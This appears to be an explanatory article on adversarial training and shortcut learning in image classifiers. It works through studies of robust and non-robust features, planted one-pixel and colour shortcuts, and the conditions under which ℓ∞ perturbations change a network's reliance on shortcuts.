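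Moayeri and colleagues' measure for their linear model has the same bias, because it is a share of squared weights, and a linear model's weights are its gradient. In the example, tripling the shortcut's scale reduces its share from 50% to 10%, although the predictions are identical. Moayeri and colleagues still found that the share rose with the shortcut's scale under ℓ∞ attacks, so reliance on the shortcut probably increased more than their plots show.

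### Shortcuts that an attack can't reverse

A well-known account of adversarial training seems to imply the opposite. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function f of a picture x, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an adversary changes each picture within the budget to make y·f(x) as small as possible. They describe adversarial training as preventing the classifier from learning useful but non-robust combinations of features.

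The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" shows that non-robust features carry information. The researchers altered each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly so that a standard network assigned it a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the picture with that class. The new labels look wrong to a person, but a network trained on these pictures reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary test pictures, so the alterations must have contained patterns that help to identify the classes.

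It is tempting to conclude that adversarial training removes shortcuts. But whether an attack can reverse a feature and whether the feature belongs to the object are separate questions, and all four combinations can occur:

| | Too large for the attack to reverse | Small enough to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature | The duck's silhouette | Faint detail in its feathers |
| Shortcut | A lake that fills the background | A faint pattern added to every duck picture |

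Ilyas and colleagues' own theory supports this reading. They analyse two classes whose features are normally distributed around means μ and −μ with covariance Σ. The standard classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ. Training against an ℓ2 adversary leaves the means as they are but blends the covariance with the identity matrix I:

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²)

where a larger budget means a smaller λ. Consider two independent features that are equally informative, one with mean 1 and variance 1, the other with mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. The standard weights are (1, 10), so at the class means both features contribute 1 to the score. With λ = 1, the robust weights are about (0.38, 0.09), and the contributions are 0.38 and 0.009. The robust classifier has nearly abandoned the faint feature, and nothing in the calculation depends on which of the two belongs to the object. If the large one is the lake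 and the faint one is the plumage, adversarial training has made the classifier rely on the lake.

*One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence from real networks trained on "unlearnable" data, which are pictures with planted shortcuts that stop a network from learning anything useful. An existing method adds faint noise, within an ℓ∞ limit, that a network easily associates with the class. After standard training on such pictures, a ResNet-18 reached only 19.6% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures, compared with 94.0% after training on clean ones. Adversarial training largely cancelled this shortcut and raised accuracy to 83.0%.

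Wu and colleagues then changed a single pixel in each picture, at a fixed position and to an extreme colour chosen for each class. Standard training on these pictures gave 15.6% accuracy. Adversarial training could not remove the shortcut, because perturbations within a small ℓ∞ budget can hide faint noise but can hardly change a pixel of extreme colour. When they combined the pixel with the faint noise, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 10.6%, close to chance for ten classes.

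### A colour shift that protects a network

A shortcut can even make a network harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues added 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, to one colour channel of CIFAR-10 pictures. They made most pictures from the first five classes redder and most from the other five greener, and shifted the rest the opposite way. They then trained ResNet-18s in the standard way on data with different ratios of typical to opposite shifts, up to 19 to 1, and attacked each network on test pictures with the same ratio as its training data.

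The stronger the correlation, the more accurate the networks were, both on unaltered pictures and under attack. The gain under attack was up to four times the gain on unaltered pictures. A lighting shift, which made pictures brighter or darker, had a similar effect, as did real backgrounds. For networks fine-tuned on ImageNet-9 pictures, keeping each object on a background from its own class raised accuracy under attack more than ordinary accuracy in nearly all cases.

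A rough calculation with Ilyas and colleagues' definition shows why the colour helps. The feature is +1 for a red shift and −1 for a green one. At a ratio of 19 to 1, its average agreement with the correct half of the classes is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. An ℓ∞ attack of 8 brightness levels can lower every red value and raise every green one by about 0.03. This changes the difference between them by 0.06, a quarter of the planted shift of 0.25. If we ignore the pictures' natural colours, the agreement falls only to 0.65. With a planted shift of 0.02, the same attack would lower the agreement to about −2.2, so the shortcut would be non-robust.

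The classes in this experiment also make colour unusually useful. In CIFAR-10's usual order, the split separates cats from dogs and cars from trucks, pairs that an attack might otherwise easily make a network confuse. Because the networks had standard training, the experiment shows only that such a shortcut would be useful in adversarial training. It doesn't measure whether adversarially trained networks use it more than standard ones.

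### When ℓ∞ attacks reduce reliance

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (January 2026) gives conditions under which perturbations help. Wang and colleagues studied a classifier with a core feature that always matches the label and a shortcut that matches the label in a fraction ζ of the training data. Each feature forms two normally distributed clusters. Its separability, m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, measures how far apart the clusters are relative to their spread. The core feature has separability m₁ and the shortcut has m₂.

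Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the classifier does. Wang and colleagues replaced it with a two-stage procedure. They fit a linear classifier to clean data, then used it to perturb the data once, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, and fit a second classifier to the perturbed data. They compared the two classifiers on test data in which the shortcut matches the label half the time.

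| Training data | ℓ2 perturbations | ℓ∞ perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Strong correlation, shortcut easier to separate (m₂ > m₁) | Can lower accuracy | Can lower accuracy |
| Strong correlation, core feature easier to separate (m₁ > m₂) | No consistent gain | Can raise accuracy |
| Moderate correlation | No consistent gain | Can raise accuracy over a wide range of m₁ and m₂ |

Experiments on synthetic two-dimensional data largely matched the theory, and so did ordinary adversarial training with a new attack at every step.

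Each feature's average agreement with the label helps explain the ℓ∞ column. For clusters centred at μ₁ and μ₂ with unit variance, these averages are μ₁ for the core feature and (2ζ − 1)μ₂ for the shortcut, and an ℓ∞ attack subtracts ε from both. If μ₁ = μ₂ = 1 and ζ = 0.6, the averages are 1 and 0.2, so an attack with ε = 0.01 reduces the core feature's average by 1% and the shortcut's by 5%. If ζ = 0.95 and μ₂ = 3, the shortcut's average is 2.7 and falls by only 0.4%. The attack therefore shifts reliance towards whichever feature agrees more strongly with the label on average.

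These results fit those of Moayeri and colleagues better than they first appear to. In both studies, ℓ2 attacks tend to favour the shortcut, and ℓ∞ attacks favour it when it is prominent enough. The regression model could not have shown an ℓ∞ attack reducing reliance on the shortcut, because its standard predictor doesn't use the shortcut at all. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain the ℓ∞ networks that depended less on backgrounds than standard networks did.

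### From linear models to networks

Zero reliance on the shortcut is an unrealistic starting point for image networks. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were relatively unbiased between a core feature and a larger-scale shortcut, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units biased models towards the shortcut, and extra depth increased the bias. A shortcut's larger scale can therefore lead a standard network to rely on it, even without adversarial training.

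The order in which a network learns features also matters. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a two-layer ReLU network trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The label depends on whether two of the inputs, each +1 or −1, have the same sign, while a third input, the shortcut, nearly always equals the label. They prove that the network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, accuracy tends towards 100% where it holds and 0% where it fails, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut present. Adversarial training of such a network would start from heavy reliance on the shortcut, and the linear regression theory does not predict what would happen next.

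Moayeri and colleagues name two further limits. Their core features and shortcuts are separate inputs, which works for a bird and its background but not for a bird whose colour is the shortcut. Their theorem also describes the ideal minimum of the adversarial loss, not the result of training on a limited number of images.

Adversarial training also does more than remove non-robust features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, distinguish attacks that manipulate predictive features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of one network. To tell them apart, they pass the original and the attacked picture to four networks that differ from the target only in their random seeds. If the attack barely changes the four networks' average output, they count it as a bug. They also built attacks designed not to transfer to other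 networks. Applying the small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training restored the original label in 86% of these cases, compared with under 5% for ordinary attacks.

Adversarially trained networks resisted these bugs very well. A bug peculiar to one network can add to its gradient, and so to its attribution map, without reflecting any pattern in the data. Removing the bug could therefore make the map cleaner without changing how much the network relies on the duck or the lake.

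To separate these effects, researchers could plant the same shortcut at several strengths, from well below the perturbation budget to well above it, then remove or swap it to measure how much each network relies on it. If the scale argument is right, an ℓ∞ network will rely on the strong versions but not the faint ones. Testing only a faint shortcut would then suggest that adversarial training cures shortcut learning, while testing only a strong one could suggest the opposite.
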